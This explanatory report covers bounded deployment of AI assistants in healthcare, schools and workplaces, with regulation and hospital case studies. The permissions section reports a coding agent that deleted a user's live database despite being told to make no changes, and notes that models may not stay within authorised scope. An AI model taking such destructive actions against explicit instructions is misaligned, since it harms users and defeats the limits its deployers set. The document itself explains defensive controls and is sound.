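# Deploying AI assistants within set limits in clinics, schools and workplaces

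## Why organisations put limits on the AI they deploy

Bounded deployment means that an organisation uses an AI system for stated tasks and sets, enforces and checks the limits on that use. For example, a hospital might have an AI system draft visit notes without access to prescriptions, with a doctor reading every draft. A school might let teachers use AI to plan lessons but not to mark essays.

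An AI assistant is a system that answers, drafts or advises for a user. It runs on a general-purpose language model, which is software that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a request. An agent is an AI assistant that can also take actions through other software, such as sending a message or changing a record. The provider is the company that builds or sells the system, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use. A deployer may also build part of the system. Arnett reported in the trade magazine *24×7* that staff at Boston Children's Hospital use Internal GPT, an interface that the hospital built and that connects to models from OpenAI. In this case, OpenAI is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

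The makers of older software usually set most of its limits when they designed it. A program that calculates a drug dose takes a weight and a drug name and returns a number, and nobody can ask it for a discharge letter. A language model responds to any text, usually fluently, whether or not anyone has tested it on that kind of request. ECRI, a US non-profit that studies the safety of medical technology, asked chatbots whether it was acceptable to place an electrosurgical return electrode (the pad through which current leaves the body during surgery) over a patient's shoulder blade. Several answered yes, Arnett reported, although that position can increase the risk of burns. ECRI ranked misuse of AI chatbots first among health technology hazards for 2026. The provider can build in some limits, but it does not know which ward, classroom or office will use its product, so the deployer has to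 set the rest.

Deployers can limit an AI system in several ways. The scope defines which tasks, people and conditions the system is meant for and which are excluded. Permissions are technical limits on what the system can read, change or send, whatever anyone asks of it. The autonomy level is how much the system may do before a person checks it, from suggesting to acting alone. Handover means passing a case to a person because it is outside the scope or too uncertain. Human review means that a person checks an output before or after it takes effect. WellSpan Health, a US group of nine hospitals, combines a narrow scope with review. Its agent ANNA handles more than 140,000 patient calls a month without a clinician present, but according to the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps*, it uses those calls only for outreach to patients who have missed care and for safety monitoring.

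### How widely organisations use AI in late 2026

In clinics, the most visible product is the ambient scribe, software that records a medical visit and drafts the clinical note. Kaiser Permanente, one of the largest US health systems, counted 7,260 Northern California physicians who used one in 2,576,627 patient encounters between October 2023 and December 2024. Fewer than half used it in 100 or more encounters, so a smaller group accounts for most of the total. By June 2026, Kaiser's scribe was available in 40 hospitals and more than 600 medical offices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Your mental health provider might be secretly tracking sessions with AI* (2026). The US Department of Veterans Affairs said it had also deployed a scribe to all its primary care providers by then.

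The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of physicians reported at least one use of AI in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The association's more prominent figure, 81%, also includes physicians who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.

Among US teachers, 62% use AI tools in their classrooms at least a little, according to Education Week's *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (2026), which surveyed 590 of them between August and October. The share was 61% a year earlier and 34% in 2023. Use may not have levelled off, however, since the research organisation RAND found that the share using AI to teach mathematics rose from 45% to 74% between 2025 and 2026. Student use has grown at least as fast. In RAND's survey of middle school, high school and college students, 48% used AI for homework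 in May 2025 and 62% did that December, according to eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises* (2026).

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms every two weeks whether they used AI in any business function. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that 24.6% said yes for the two weeks to October 4, 2026, up from 17.3% the previous November. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, used the Bureau's data to calculate a recent average of 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees. Later values may not be comparable, because since October 19 the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI, under a presidential order.

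Workers report more AI use than firms do. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compared two surveys from late 2025 and found that about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work, while about 18% of firms had adopted AI. Most of that gap comes from counting a shop with three staff the same as a bank. When the Census Bureau working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) weighted firms by employment, the 18% rose to 32%. The remaining nine points may reflect workers using chatbots their employers have not adopted, or only differences in the surveys' questions and respondents.

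Rules for AI have lagged behind its use. Half of schools have no AI policy, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as reported in Constantin's *Only 6% of teachers say their school’s AI policy is clear* (2026). Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small-business owners who had been through its training programme, a group that does not represent small firms in general. About 74% of the owners who use AI had no formal policy on how employees may use it, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Most of these owners' AI use still involves assistants, with 86% relying on standalone chatbots and 18% on agents (The Tribune, *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses*, 2026).

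### The case in seven premises

The argument for bounded deployment concerns a particular system in a particular organisation. It does not concern AI in general. It runs as follows:

1. The deployer can delimit the task.
2. The deployer can enforce the limits, whatever users ask of the system.
3. The deployer can start with little autonomy and widen it on evidence.
4. The system or the staff recognise cases outside the limits and hand them over to a person who can deal with them.
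5. People catch the errors that remain, and keep the skill to do so.
6. The arrangement stays valid over time, and someone answers for harm.
7. The value left inside the limits exceeds the cost of the arrangement.

If all seven hold, the organisation has good reason to deploy the system within those limits.

Kaiser's scribe is a favourable case for premise 1. Each visit yields one draft note, and Kaiser Permanente states that the tool makes no decisions or recommendations about care. Enforcement is less straightforward. Kaiser Permanente's *Quality assurance informs large scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation* reports that use is voluntary for clinicians, who seek the patient's approval before they record. Ligia Pacheco, a psychiatric social worker at Kaiser, told the Los Angeles Times that at her own medical appointment the doctor announced the recording instead of asking, and stopped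 it when she refused. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a Kaiser clinical social worker and union steward, told the paper that managers recommend the scribe to colleagues who face discipline over late notes. A Kaiser spokesperson answered that no one is recorded without their knowledge and consent. These few accounts, one from a member of a union bargaining committee, don't show how often consent goes wrong, and in Kaiser's own survey of 118 patients only 8% felt any discomfort with the tool. But a rule that relies on a hurried doctor to ask for consent is a weaker limit than a permission that software enforces.

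Premise 3 requires evidence, which always concerns a particular product in a particular use. During a ten-week pilot in 2023, Kaiser's researchers scored 35 of the scribe's transcripts, which averaged 48 out of 50 for accuracy, lack of bias and other qualities. Kaiser then changed vendors before the 2024 rollout. Even if 35 transcripts were a large enough sample, the score applied to the earlier product and could not by itself justify using the later one in millions of visits. This also bears on premise 6, because a deployer can keep its scope and rules unchanged and still find that its evidence no longer applies after the underlying system changes.

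Some organisations first use AI for work outside patient care, which allows time for evidence to develop. Stanford Medicine Children's Health offers its internal chatbot mainly to nonclinical staff, who mostly use it to edit and condense text. Keith Morse, the physician in charge of medical informatics there, told Arnett that staff should develop their judgement through administrative tasks before anyone discusses AI that identifies sepsis or directs care.

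Handover depends on someone noticing that a case is outside the AI's limits. An AI scribe cannot be expected to detect that a patient with HIV would rather keep part of the conversation out of the chart, so the clinician has to know this or the patient has to say so.

Much of the argument depends on premise 5, which has two parts. The first is that reviewers catch errors. The American Hospital Association reported an easy example from Intermountain Health's chief executive, in which a nurse had written that housekeepers got a room ready and an AI summary of the record said staff had "cleaned the patient". Anyone reading that would notice the mistake. Felix Busch, a radiology researcher at the Technical University of Munich, worries more about omissions, because a scan summary that leaves out a lung nodule still reads well and gives the reader no cue to check the original. The second part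 is that reviewers stay able to review. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, compares clinicians who supervise automated decisions with airline pilots, who missed warnings, trusted automation too much and lost manual skill after autopilots arrived in the 1970s and 1980s. Research, redesign and training reduced those problems in aviation. In the American Medical Association survey, 70% of physicians were very or somewhat concerned that medical students and residents would lose skills, while 28% had the same concern about themselves. Those figures measure concern rather than actual skill loss, and physicians are poorly placed to notice the decline of a skill they no longer use.

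Several of the premises are in tension. Review takes time, so the more thoroughly people check (premise 5), the less value remains (premise 7). WellSpan's chief operating officer says that a person reviews all of ANNA's cases upfront. If that covered all 140,000 monthly calls and each check took one minute, the checking would take more than 2,300 hours a month, the work of roughly fifteen full-time staff. Wider autonomy would reduce the checking, but it would also give people less practice at the work they are supposed to supervise. Accountability also depends on review. Boston Children's tells its staff that responsibility for any care decision lies with the clinician. This makes someone answerable for harm, but it is fair only if the clinician can catch the system's mistakes.

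The premises also differ in what happens when they fail. If the evidence never supports wider autonomy, the deployment continues with the system drafting and a person approving. If nobody can define the boundaries of the task, the other limits have no defined task to apply to.

The argument also has a gap. Premise 7 compares the value of a bounded system, such as the nearly 16,000 hours of documentation time that Kaiser Permanente reports saving, with its price and the burden of checking. This comparison can show that bounded deployment is better than no deployment, but showing that it is better than looser deployment also requires knowing that the limits prevent more harm than they cause.

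### Three rival views

People who favour wider autonomy argue that delay harms patients too, and that nobody files an incident report when a useful system doesn't reach a patient in time. Daniel Barchi, chief information officer of the 150-hospital group CommonSpirit Health, gave part of this argument at the American Hospital Association's 2026 summit. Next to the metrics for CommonSpirit's 260 active AI tools, he posts the number of people who died in North American hospital parking lots and garages in the previous year, which was 120. On this view, hospitals live with risk everywhere, and it is a mistake to treat AI as uniquely dangerous while ignoring its potential. The figure shows that hospitals tolerate other risks, but supporting the argument would require an estimate of how many people a slower rollout harms. Barchi stops well short of the full position. CommonSpirit keeps a clinician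 between the patient and any tool that would diagnose or act alone, and its governance committee has rejected 17 proposed uses.

The argument for open access, with responsibility left to the user, is that an adult with a question about her own health knows her circumstances better than any institution does, and no institution can foresee every question well enough to write a rule for it. AHRQ's advice to patients comes close to this view. It treats public chatbots as a possible starting point and asks patients to consult a healthcare provider before making any decision based on an AI answer alone. In the American Medical Association survey, 70% of physicians regarded patients' use of general-purpose chatbots for health information as positive or neutral, but 49% would never or rarely want patients to use AI to interpret pathology results. That preference amounts to a scope limit that nobody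 enforces. The difficulty with open access is that it relies on users to tell a good answer from a bad one, and a member of staff who has to ask a chatbot where an electrode goes is unlikely to recognise a wrong answer.

Some people think certain activities should stay closed to AI however well it performs. Marcucci-Morris argues that therapy depends on privacy and trust between two people, and that recording a session changes how the patient behaves. Making an AI scribe more accurate would not address her objection. Schools have so far used both bans and pauses. New York City prohibited companion chatbots, and *Teachers Debate AI in Classrooms* (Education Week, 2026) reported that in September 2026 New York and Los Angeles, the two largest US districts, slowed pupils' use of AI while they considered what to allow. Bounded deployment can include exclusions like these, and some are already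 law. The disagreement is over whether good evidence could ever justify lifting one.

A prohibition also has to satisfy premise 2, and homework is a discouraging example. K-12 Dive reported that only 9% of middle schoolers and 7% of high schoolers told RAND their school permits AI for homework. Most students in RAND's wider sample were using it at the time. Only about one in three said their school had a schoolwide rule, so many of those using AI were not breaking one.

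## Defining the scope of a deployed AI

Premise 1 is that the deployer can delimit the task, which it does by writing down a scope. A scope is usable if two staff members who have never discussed it would agree on whether a given request falls inside it. "Supports clinicians with documentation" fails that test because nurses will disagree about whether it covers referral letters. "Drafts the note of an outpatient visit, from the recording, for the doctor who held the visit" comes much closer to passing.

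### Capability, refusals and staff policy

A model can nearly always do more than its scope allows. The model behind a scribe can also write a discharge letter, translate it into Polish and propose a dose. That ability doesn't justify including those tasks, because the deployer has evidence only for the uses that somebody has tested. AHRQ advises clinicians to ask for a tool's intended use, validated performance, suitable patient populations and known sources of error, and to proceed cautiously if nobody can supply them. A scope can also include uses that the tool doesn't perform reliably. For example, adding children to a scribe's scope doesn't make it accurate when a toddler is crying in the room.

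Providers train models to refuse certain requests, such as instructions for making a weapon, and these refusals mostly apply to all their customers. They may therefore block information that a particular customer needs, such as frank answers about lethal doses for a poison centre. They also don't cover limits specific to one customer. For example, no provider trains a model to decline lesson plans because one school wants to restrict it to the science department.

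The scope of a deployed AI describes the system's job, and the deployer uses it to decide what to test, which permissions to grant and which cases to hand over. A staff policy governs what employees do, as when a hospital forbids them to paste patients' names into a chatbot. Policies are useful because they can cover conduct that software cannot observe, such as whether a doctor read a draft before signing it. An employee who uses a chatbot that the employer never adopted may well be breaking a policy, but no scope exists for that use.

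### Three ways to state a scope

A deployer can list permitted tasks, list exclusions, or set conditions on the person or the case. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, a US state law in force since August 2025, does all three. It lets licensed therapists use AI for scheduling, billing, messages about logistics, therapy notes and lists of outside resources. It forbids them to let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, conduct therapeutic communication with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. Therapists may use AI with a recorded or transcribed session only if they first tell the client in writing that AI will be used and for what purpose, and the client agrees in writing. Accepting broad terms of use does not count as consent. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

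The safest way to define an AI's scope is to list the tasks it may do, because the list excludes anything nobody anticipated. But the list doesn't settle what each task includes. "Preparing therapy notes" might include writing whether the client is improving, which is a clinical judgement. The limits are clearer when a task can be defined by specific items, as with Utah's lists of drugs for AI prescription renewals, but few office or classroom tasks can be itemized this way.

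Defining scope by exclusions leaves staff free to find uses that the deployer did not foresee, whether good or bad. Exclusions also tend to carry qualifications. For example, the Illinois statute that commentators often describe as a ban on AI therapy bars AI-generated treatment plans only where no licensed professional reviews and approves them, which makes that exclusion a rule about human review.

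A condition on an AI's scope depends on a person or some part of the system being able to tell whether it is met. Limiting use to adults does little if the software cannot tell who is typing, and a routine question can turn into an emergency halfway through a conversation. Conditions about people can also leave odd gaps in who is covered. The Illinois definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so the consent rule for recorded sessions, as worded, binds a clinical social worker but not a psychiatrist with a medical licence.

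A deployer does best to list the permitted tasks and explicitly exclude the most closely related ones. A hospital that writes "drafts the visit note" should add "does not propose diagnoses", because people will first disagree about whether drafting the note includes proposing a diagnosis.

### Decision support and medical devices in the United States

US law already sets some of the limits on clinical software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can require clearance or approval before a company sells one. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency now interprets that exemption. The FDA issued it on January 29 as a minor correction to a January 6 version, which had replaced guidance from 2022. Critics of the 2022 text, including the present chairman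 of the Senate's health committee, had argued that the FDA imposed conditions with no basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The new guidance isn't binding on the agency or companies.

To stay outside the definition of a device, a software function has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace or continuous glucose readings.
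2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on it.

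Software that makes such recommendations to patients fails the third criterion and counts as a device.

A small change to a product can bring it under the FDA's oversight of medical devices. One of the FDA's examples is a function that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against this function, but it will oversee it as a device if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. The FDA's reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even against the evidence. This bias grows when a clinician has no time to consider anything else. The type of input matters as much. A program may turn a radiologist's written findings into a summary with a diagnostic recommendation, but it is a device if it analyzes the scan itself.

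The third criterion normally rules out software that gives a single specific answer. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the function otherwise qualifies. The statute does not exempt these functions, so the agency could withdraw this policy without a change in the law.

The fourth criterion is probably the hardest to meet for developers who build on general-purpose language models. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they developed and validated the software and on what data, and that the output show relevant facts about the patient, including missing inputs. One FDA example is a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It still counts as a device, partly because the clinician cannot see which variables drove a recommendation. Having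 a language model write out its reasons might not fix this, since those reasons may not be what produced the answer.

### High-risk uses and bans in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems largely by use. High-risk uses are lawful but carry duties such as risk management and human oversight. INNOQ's *Annex III* summarises the high-risk uses in education as decisions on admission, assessment of learning outcomes, assessment of a person's level of education, and monitoring of exams. In employment, they include systems intended to analyse and filter job applications or evaluate candidates, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The high-risk category therefore covers software that marks a test but not a teacher's lesson planner.

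The Act makes an exception for systems that work in a listed area but do not materially influence decisions, for example because they perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task. A provider that relies on the exception must document why. The exception does not cover any system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate them. The European Commission applies this restriction even to software that assigns pupils to schools using sibling attendance and commuting distance, which many administrators would consider logistics.

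These duties were due to apply on August 2, 2026. An amending regulation, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* dates to July 24, came into force on July 27. It moved the date for education and employment systems to December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). An employer that buys hiring software this autumn can therefore look up whether the use is high-risk, but the duties for high-risk systems will not apply to it for more than a year.

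The postponement did not affect the Act's existing prohibitions. Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, notes that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force and added two prohibited practices to the existing eight. These cover AI that generates intimate images of people without their consent and AI that generates child sexual abuse material. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* explains that both additions apply from December 2, 2026.

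### Three hard cases

An AI scribe's scope might be to draft visit notes. These notes usually include an assessment, in which the doctor names what the patient probably has. If the doctor said it aloud, the scribe is recording a judgement, but if the doctor said nothing and the scribe fills in the assessment from the symptoms, it has proposed a diagnosis, even though nobody has changed its scope. Both versions appear in the same place and the same prose, so the doctor may not notice the difference.

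Under the FDA's guidance, a function that suggests possible diagnoses to a clinician based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values can avoid device regulation, provided that the clinician reviews, revises and finalises the output. A scribe that analysed the sound of a cough to diagnose bronchitis would be a device, because the FDA counts this as analysing a signal. Covington considered it unclear how the agency views the full range of documentation tools. The hospital can set a stricter rule than the law does by requiring that the assessment contain only what somebody said in the room and otherwise stay blank. Staff can test whether the scribe follows this rule by checking a sample of notes against the recordings.

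Billing is harder to exclude from an AI scribe's scope. Insurers use billing codes to identify what a clinician did and decide what to pay. South Shore Health in Massachusetts judges scribe pilots on documentation time, after-hours work and potential effects on billing and charge capture, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Why some CIOs are reining in AI*. MultiCare, a health system in Washington State, measured coding outcomes when it compared three scribes among roughly 550 clinicians, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems embed AI into enterprise strategy*. A fuller note can support a higher charge even if the software never suggests a code, so banning code suggestions may not stop a scribe from affecting bills. Higher bills are also hard to call unintended if the hospital chose the scribe for its coding results.

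The same difficulty is easier to see with the CV summariser. Suppose an employer uses software to reduce each of 300 applications to five lines, and the software's scope excludes ranking or rejecting applicants. The summaries must still appear in some order, and a recruiter who stops reading once she has ten people to interview has rejected everyone further down. If the order reflects the model's estimate of fit, the employer is using a ranking even though the scope excludes it.

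The European Commission rejected the exception for preparatory tasks for a comparable system, which matches jobseekers with vacancies, because its recommendations directly affect which candidates are referred to employers. The same reasoning would seem to cover summaries listed in order of fit. Shuffling the summaries separately for each recruiter removes the ranking, although a summary can still favour a candidate through what it leaves out. With shuffled lists, the employer can also check whether applicants near the top get more interviews. If they do, position alone is determining some outcomes, and the recruiters need to read further down the list.

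In the third case, a pupil working on fractions tells the homework helper that she can't face going home. The school's scope permits help with homework and excludes counselling. The tool's purpose hasn't changed, but any output it gives next, including a polite reply that it can only discuss mathematics, is a response to a child in distress.

The Illinois law is of limited help to the school. It counts emotional support and reassurance as therapeutic communication only when they are given in a clinical or professional setting and are intended to address a mental health concern. A homework helper probably falls outside that definition. If the school's licensed social worker offered pupils the same model for support, the same reply would probably be unlawful. The law's ban on letting AI detect emotions or mental states might also stop the social worker from using software that flags distress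 in pupils' messages, the function a worried school would most want. The EU's ban on inferring emotions is narrower, since the Commission's guidelines confine it to inferences from biometric data such as faces and voices, which excludes typed words.

The school can limit how the homework helper responds to pupils, though not what they write to it. For instance, it can require the helper to stop tutoring, answer briefly and kindly, and pass the message to a named adult. Premise 1 therefore holds for the helper only with the support of premise 4, because the helper's scope has to include how it responds to messages outside that scope.

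### Purpose or effect

The American and European rules mostly start from purpose, applying to software "intended for" a function or "intended to be used" in a certain way. This makes sense because a provider knows the purpose before the first sale and can design and test for it, whereas effects appear only in use and differ from one recruiter to the next. A scope defined by effects alone would also have no clear limit, since even a spelling checker can influence who gets a job.

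The weakness is that whoever writes the statement of purpose can strongly influence the classification; a vendor can, for example, describe a ranking as a reading list. Regulators have partly allowed for this. The Commission looked at which candidates the system's output actually shows employers, and the FDA notes that some developers may need usability tests to show that clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation.

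A deployer can similarly state the scope by purpose and then test it by effect, asking what the doctor, recruiter or pupil would have done without the output. If the summariser turns out to determine who gets an interview, the employer has to change the tool or openly add that decision to the scope, with the evidence and review that a hiring decision needs. Without such a test, the tool's actual role can gradually expand while the written scope stays the same.

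### Exclusions that evidence cannot lift

Hospitals also exclude uses that the law would allow. *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy* (Bruce, 2026) reported in October that technology chiefs at Mass General Brigham, Reid Health and other health systems still ruled out some uses. Reid's caution comes partly from experience. Its chief information officer, Muhammad Siddiqui, said in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI regrets?* that the organisation had pursued ideas that sounded interesting before it had fully defined the problem, and that it now starts from the operational need. South Shore's governing council exists partly so that the hospital can reject uses as often as it approves them.

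Autonomy is a more specific worry. *Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports a survey in which 62.5% of health system leaders named misinterpretation of data as the top risk when AI runs without human oversight, and 75% relied on people to validate its output. Every published share is a multiple of one eighth, so the survey may have had as few as eight respondents, and it illustrates the concern but doesn't show how common it is.

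A hospital that decides against using AI for therapy can reverse that decision next year, but a legal ban removes the choice and so needs a stronger justification. Illinois legislators passed their ban almost unanimously, at least partly in response to news of therapy chatbots that had given harmful recommendations, according to Silverboard and Santana (2025), in *New Illinois Law Restricts Use of AI in Mental Health Therapy*. Mario Treto, Jr., who heads the state's professional regulator, contrasted qualified professionals with "computer programs that pull information from all corners of the internet", as quoted in Open Minds' *Illinois Enacts Law Prohibiting AI Therapy*. Better software could in principle answer this objection, because it concerns quality. The law also aims to protect the jobs of behavioural health providers, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts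 Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025), and better software would not achieve that.

The best argument for a ban is that inspectors can enforce it, whatever the product's current quality. An inspector can tell fairly easily whether a clinic lets software talk to clients in place of a therapist. Judging whether the software does this well would take months of transcripts and outcomes, and the people best placed to complain are often unwell or very young. Deployers and vendors also save or earn money by interpreting a flexible rule generously. Where harm is serious and hard to observe, a crude rule that inspectors can enforce may protect more people than a precise one they cannot. Another reason to ban emotion recognition at work is that a worker whose employer reads her face all day has lost something even if every reading is correct, and she is in a poor position to refuse.

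Opponents of a ban usually argue that it pushes people towards worse services. A client who cannot get a supervised AI service from a clinic can open a consumer chatbot, where no therapist reads the transcript. The Illinois statute only partly prevents this. It forbids companies to offer or advertise AI therapy to the public, but it exempts self-help materials that do not purport to be therapy, so a general-purpose chatbot that makes no such claim may well be exempt. Pupils' use of AI for homework in schools that do not permit it also supports the argument. But to defeat the case for a ban, opponents need evidence about what people do instead, because some of those who lose an AI service will see a therapist or talk to a friend, and others will get no help at all.

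The reply also applies to some bans much more than to others. People seek out comfort and homework help for themselves, so a ban on institutions providing them sends some people to tools that no school or clinic supervises. Nobody looks for a private service that reports their mood to their manager, so a law that forbids employers to run one does not shift the use elsewhere.

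## Permissions that limit what the AI can read, change and send

A written scope does not restrict software until someone turns it into settings. Premise 2, that the deployer can enforce the limits, therefore depends largely on permissions.

A language model only produces text. When an agent moves an appointment, the model writes a request in a fixed format, and separate software reads the request and carries it out. A permission is a check in that software. It compares the request with a rule the deployer set beforehand and blocks the action if the rule forbids it, whatever led the model to produce the request.

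An instruction such as "do not change prescriptions" is text that the provider or deployer puts ahead of the user's message. Models have learned to follow such instructions and usually do. But a model processes the instruction together with all the other text it receives, so it may misread the instruction, give more weight to what the user says later, or lose track of the instruction in a long conversation. If the instruction is the only limit, nothing then stops the model from changing a prescription.

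Singapore's government bases much of its advice on this difference. The Infocomm Media Development Authority's (IMDA) voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using access controls to make a tool unavailable to an agent, rather than relying on prompts that tell the agent not to use it. IMDA launched the framework in January, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and revised it in May after comments from more than 60 companies.

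In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his live database after he told it to make no changes. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. This would protect live data by limiting the agent's access instead of relying on it to follow instructions. More capable models still need such limits, since AI laboratories reported in 2026 that their strongest models do not always stay within their authorised scope.

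### One request in a hospital record system

Suppose a hospital has connected an agent to its patient records. The agent may write summaries and draft letters, but it may not prescribe. A ward doctor types, "Summarise this patient's kidney results, adjust her antibiotic dose and send her family doctor a letter."

The hospital's instructions come first. They prevent most honest mistakes, because the model will usually reply that it cannot change a dose. They can also cover preferences that access rules can't, such as keeping letters short. Here, though, the doctor is entitled to prescribe and has asked directly, so the model may treat her request as overriding the instruction.

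The hospital can also have the software look up approved documents, such as its own dosing guideline, and give the text to the model, which then relies less on what it learned in training. Boston Children's connected its Internal GPT to the hospital's intranet and document libraries, and the answers point staff to the original document, Arnett reported. Busch, the Munich radiology researcher, warned in the same article that retrieval "can fail silently", because the library may be incomplete or out of date and the model may blend what it retrieves with what it already learned. If the library still holds last year's antibiotic guideline, for example, a doctor may get a wrong dose that cites the hospital's own document. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company whose agent answers security questionnaires, ran into this problem when its library held expired versions of documents. It added version and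 expiry details so that the software selects only current ones, according to IMDA.

Filters check the text that enters or leaves the model. They work well on text with a recognisable form, such as another patient's record number in a letter or a dose above the permitted maximum. A deployer can use a second model to filter harmful content that takes many forms, but that model can also make mistakes. Some companies use people instead. Stability Solutions, which builds data infrastructure, has employees vet outside messages before its public-facing agent receives them, although it expects to drop this check as the agent improves. None of these filters is likely to catch a dose that is normal for most adults but too high for a particular patient's kidneys.

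The list of permitted tools is a firmer limit. A tool is a function that the agent can call, such as "find results" or "create letter". If the hospital leaves "change prescription" off the list, the agent can't call it. IMDA advises deployers to give each agent only the tools and data that its task needs. The list doesn't control how well the agent uses a permitted tool, so a letter could still go to the wrong practice. The hospital can reduce that risk by having the tool accept only the address of the patient's registered family doctor. A tool list does little to limit an agent that operates a computer through its screen, as a person does, because that single tool gives the agent access to everything that can be reached through the screen.

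The record system can also give the agent read-only access, which protects the prescription even if somebody later gives the agent the wrong tool. But an agent that can read a psychiatric note and write letters can still put the note's contents in a letter, because doing so doesn't change the record.

The agent therefore saves the letter to the doctor's drafts and has no permission to send it. The Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, developers and researchers, recommends a similar step in a guide announced in July (CHAI, 2026). Under the guide, an authenticated person should sign off an agent's output before it enters the record, and data that the agent added or changed should be clearly marked. Software can verify that the doctor signed, but not that she read the letter closely enough to catch an error.

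If the agent logs in under the doctor's name, nobody can later tell her actions from the agent's. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to a person or department accountable for it, and recording whether the agent acted alone or on someone's behalf. As a rule of thumb, users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. This stops the doctor's agent from opening files she is not allowed to see, but the agent can still open everything she is allowed to see unless the hospital also limits its access to the patient she has selected.

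Logs record which documents the agent retrieved, which tools it called and which requests the software blocked. They don't prevent anything by themselves, and somebody has to look at them. IMDA suggests automatic alerts for events such as attempted unauthorised access. In this case, the hospital would learn from an alert that its agent had tried to change a prescription.

Finally, the hospital needs a way to stop the agent, for instance by cancelling its credentials. This prevents further actions but doesn't recall a letter already sent. IMDA also advises that systems deny actions by default when the approval process fails, such as when no supervisor can be reached, so that safety doesn't depend on someone being available to stop the agent.

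In this example, the permissions stopped the AI from changing the prescription or sending the letter. The doctor can still see a suggested dose on her screen and enter it herself.

### The assistant at Saint-Luc in Brussels

Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, has put several of these limits into daily use. In *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025) describe an assistant that staff open inside Epic, the hospital's patient record software. The model, Qwen3-235B, runs on the hospital's own server, and no patient data leave the hospital's infrastructure. The server cost $400,000, but the hospital also uses it for research and clinical coding. Griot and colleagues estimate that the hardware for a smaller model would cost under $50,000.

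When a doctor opens the assistant, Epic issues an access token, a digital pass that determines what the assistant can retrieve. The token depends on the doctor's role, the selected patient and the permissions the hospital has configured for the application. If the model requests a record the doctor isn't allowed to see, Epic doesn't supply it. The hospital's existing access rules for staff therefore apply to the assistant too. The paper describes how the assistant reads records and drafts text, but it doesn't state whether the token would also block changes to records.

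The hospital also limits how much the model receives. For each question, the software supplies basic details such as allergies and medications, each with its date, and up to 20 signed documents within a limit of 50,000 characters. It takes only the ten most recent discharge letters, consultation reports and imaging reports from the Brussels network through which care providers share files. Searches of the medical literature run on a local copy of selected parts of PubMed, a database of biomedical research, so the software doesn't send a doctor's question to an outside search engine. Every answer lists its sources, and links open only if they are on an approved list.

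These choices also determine what the assistant will miss. If a patient has a long history, an important letter may fall outside the budget. During the pilot, one physician noticed that the assistant seemed to have imaging reports but no pathology, and the team traced one omission to pathology results that the hospital's data interface had not indexed correctly. A doctor reading the summary can't easily tell whether a missing result doesn't exist or the assistant couldn't reach it, and the source list helps only if the doctor knows what should be on it.

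The pilot ran for a month with 28 senior physicians from nine specialties. Eighteen used the assistant daily, five stopped after trying it, and together they held 482 conversations. The hospital then opened it to physicians, nurses and students, and 1,028 people used it in 14,910 conversations between May 8 and October 13, 2025. Of those people, 561 used it at least weekly. Adoption on this scale shows that an assistant with tight access controls can still be convenient enough for busy staff. It is much weaker evidence about safety, because the study did not measure patient outcomes or time saved, and staff rated fewer than 1% of the assistant's replies.

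Users' requests are more informative about permissions. In the five months after the pilot, users sought specific information in 36.8% of conversations, summaries in 26.5% and help with notes in 20.7%. They asked for clinical decision support in another 11%, or 1,643 conversations. In the pilot, a quarter of conversations had opened with a question about possible diagnoses. One physician asked what might explain a patient's falling oxygen level, and the assistant's list included tuberculosis, which the team had not considered and decided to rule out.

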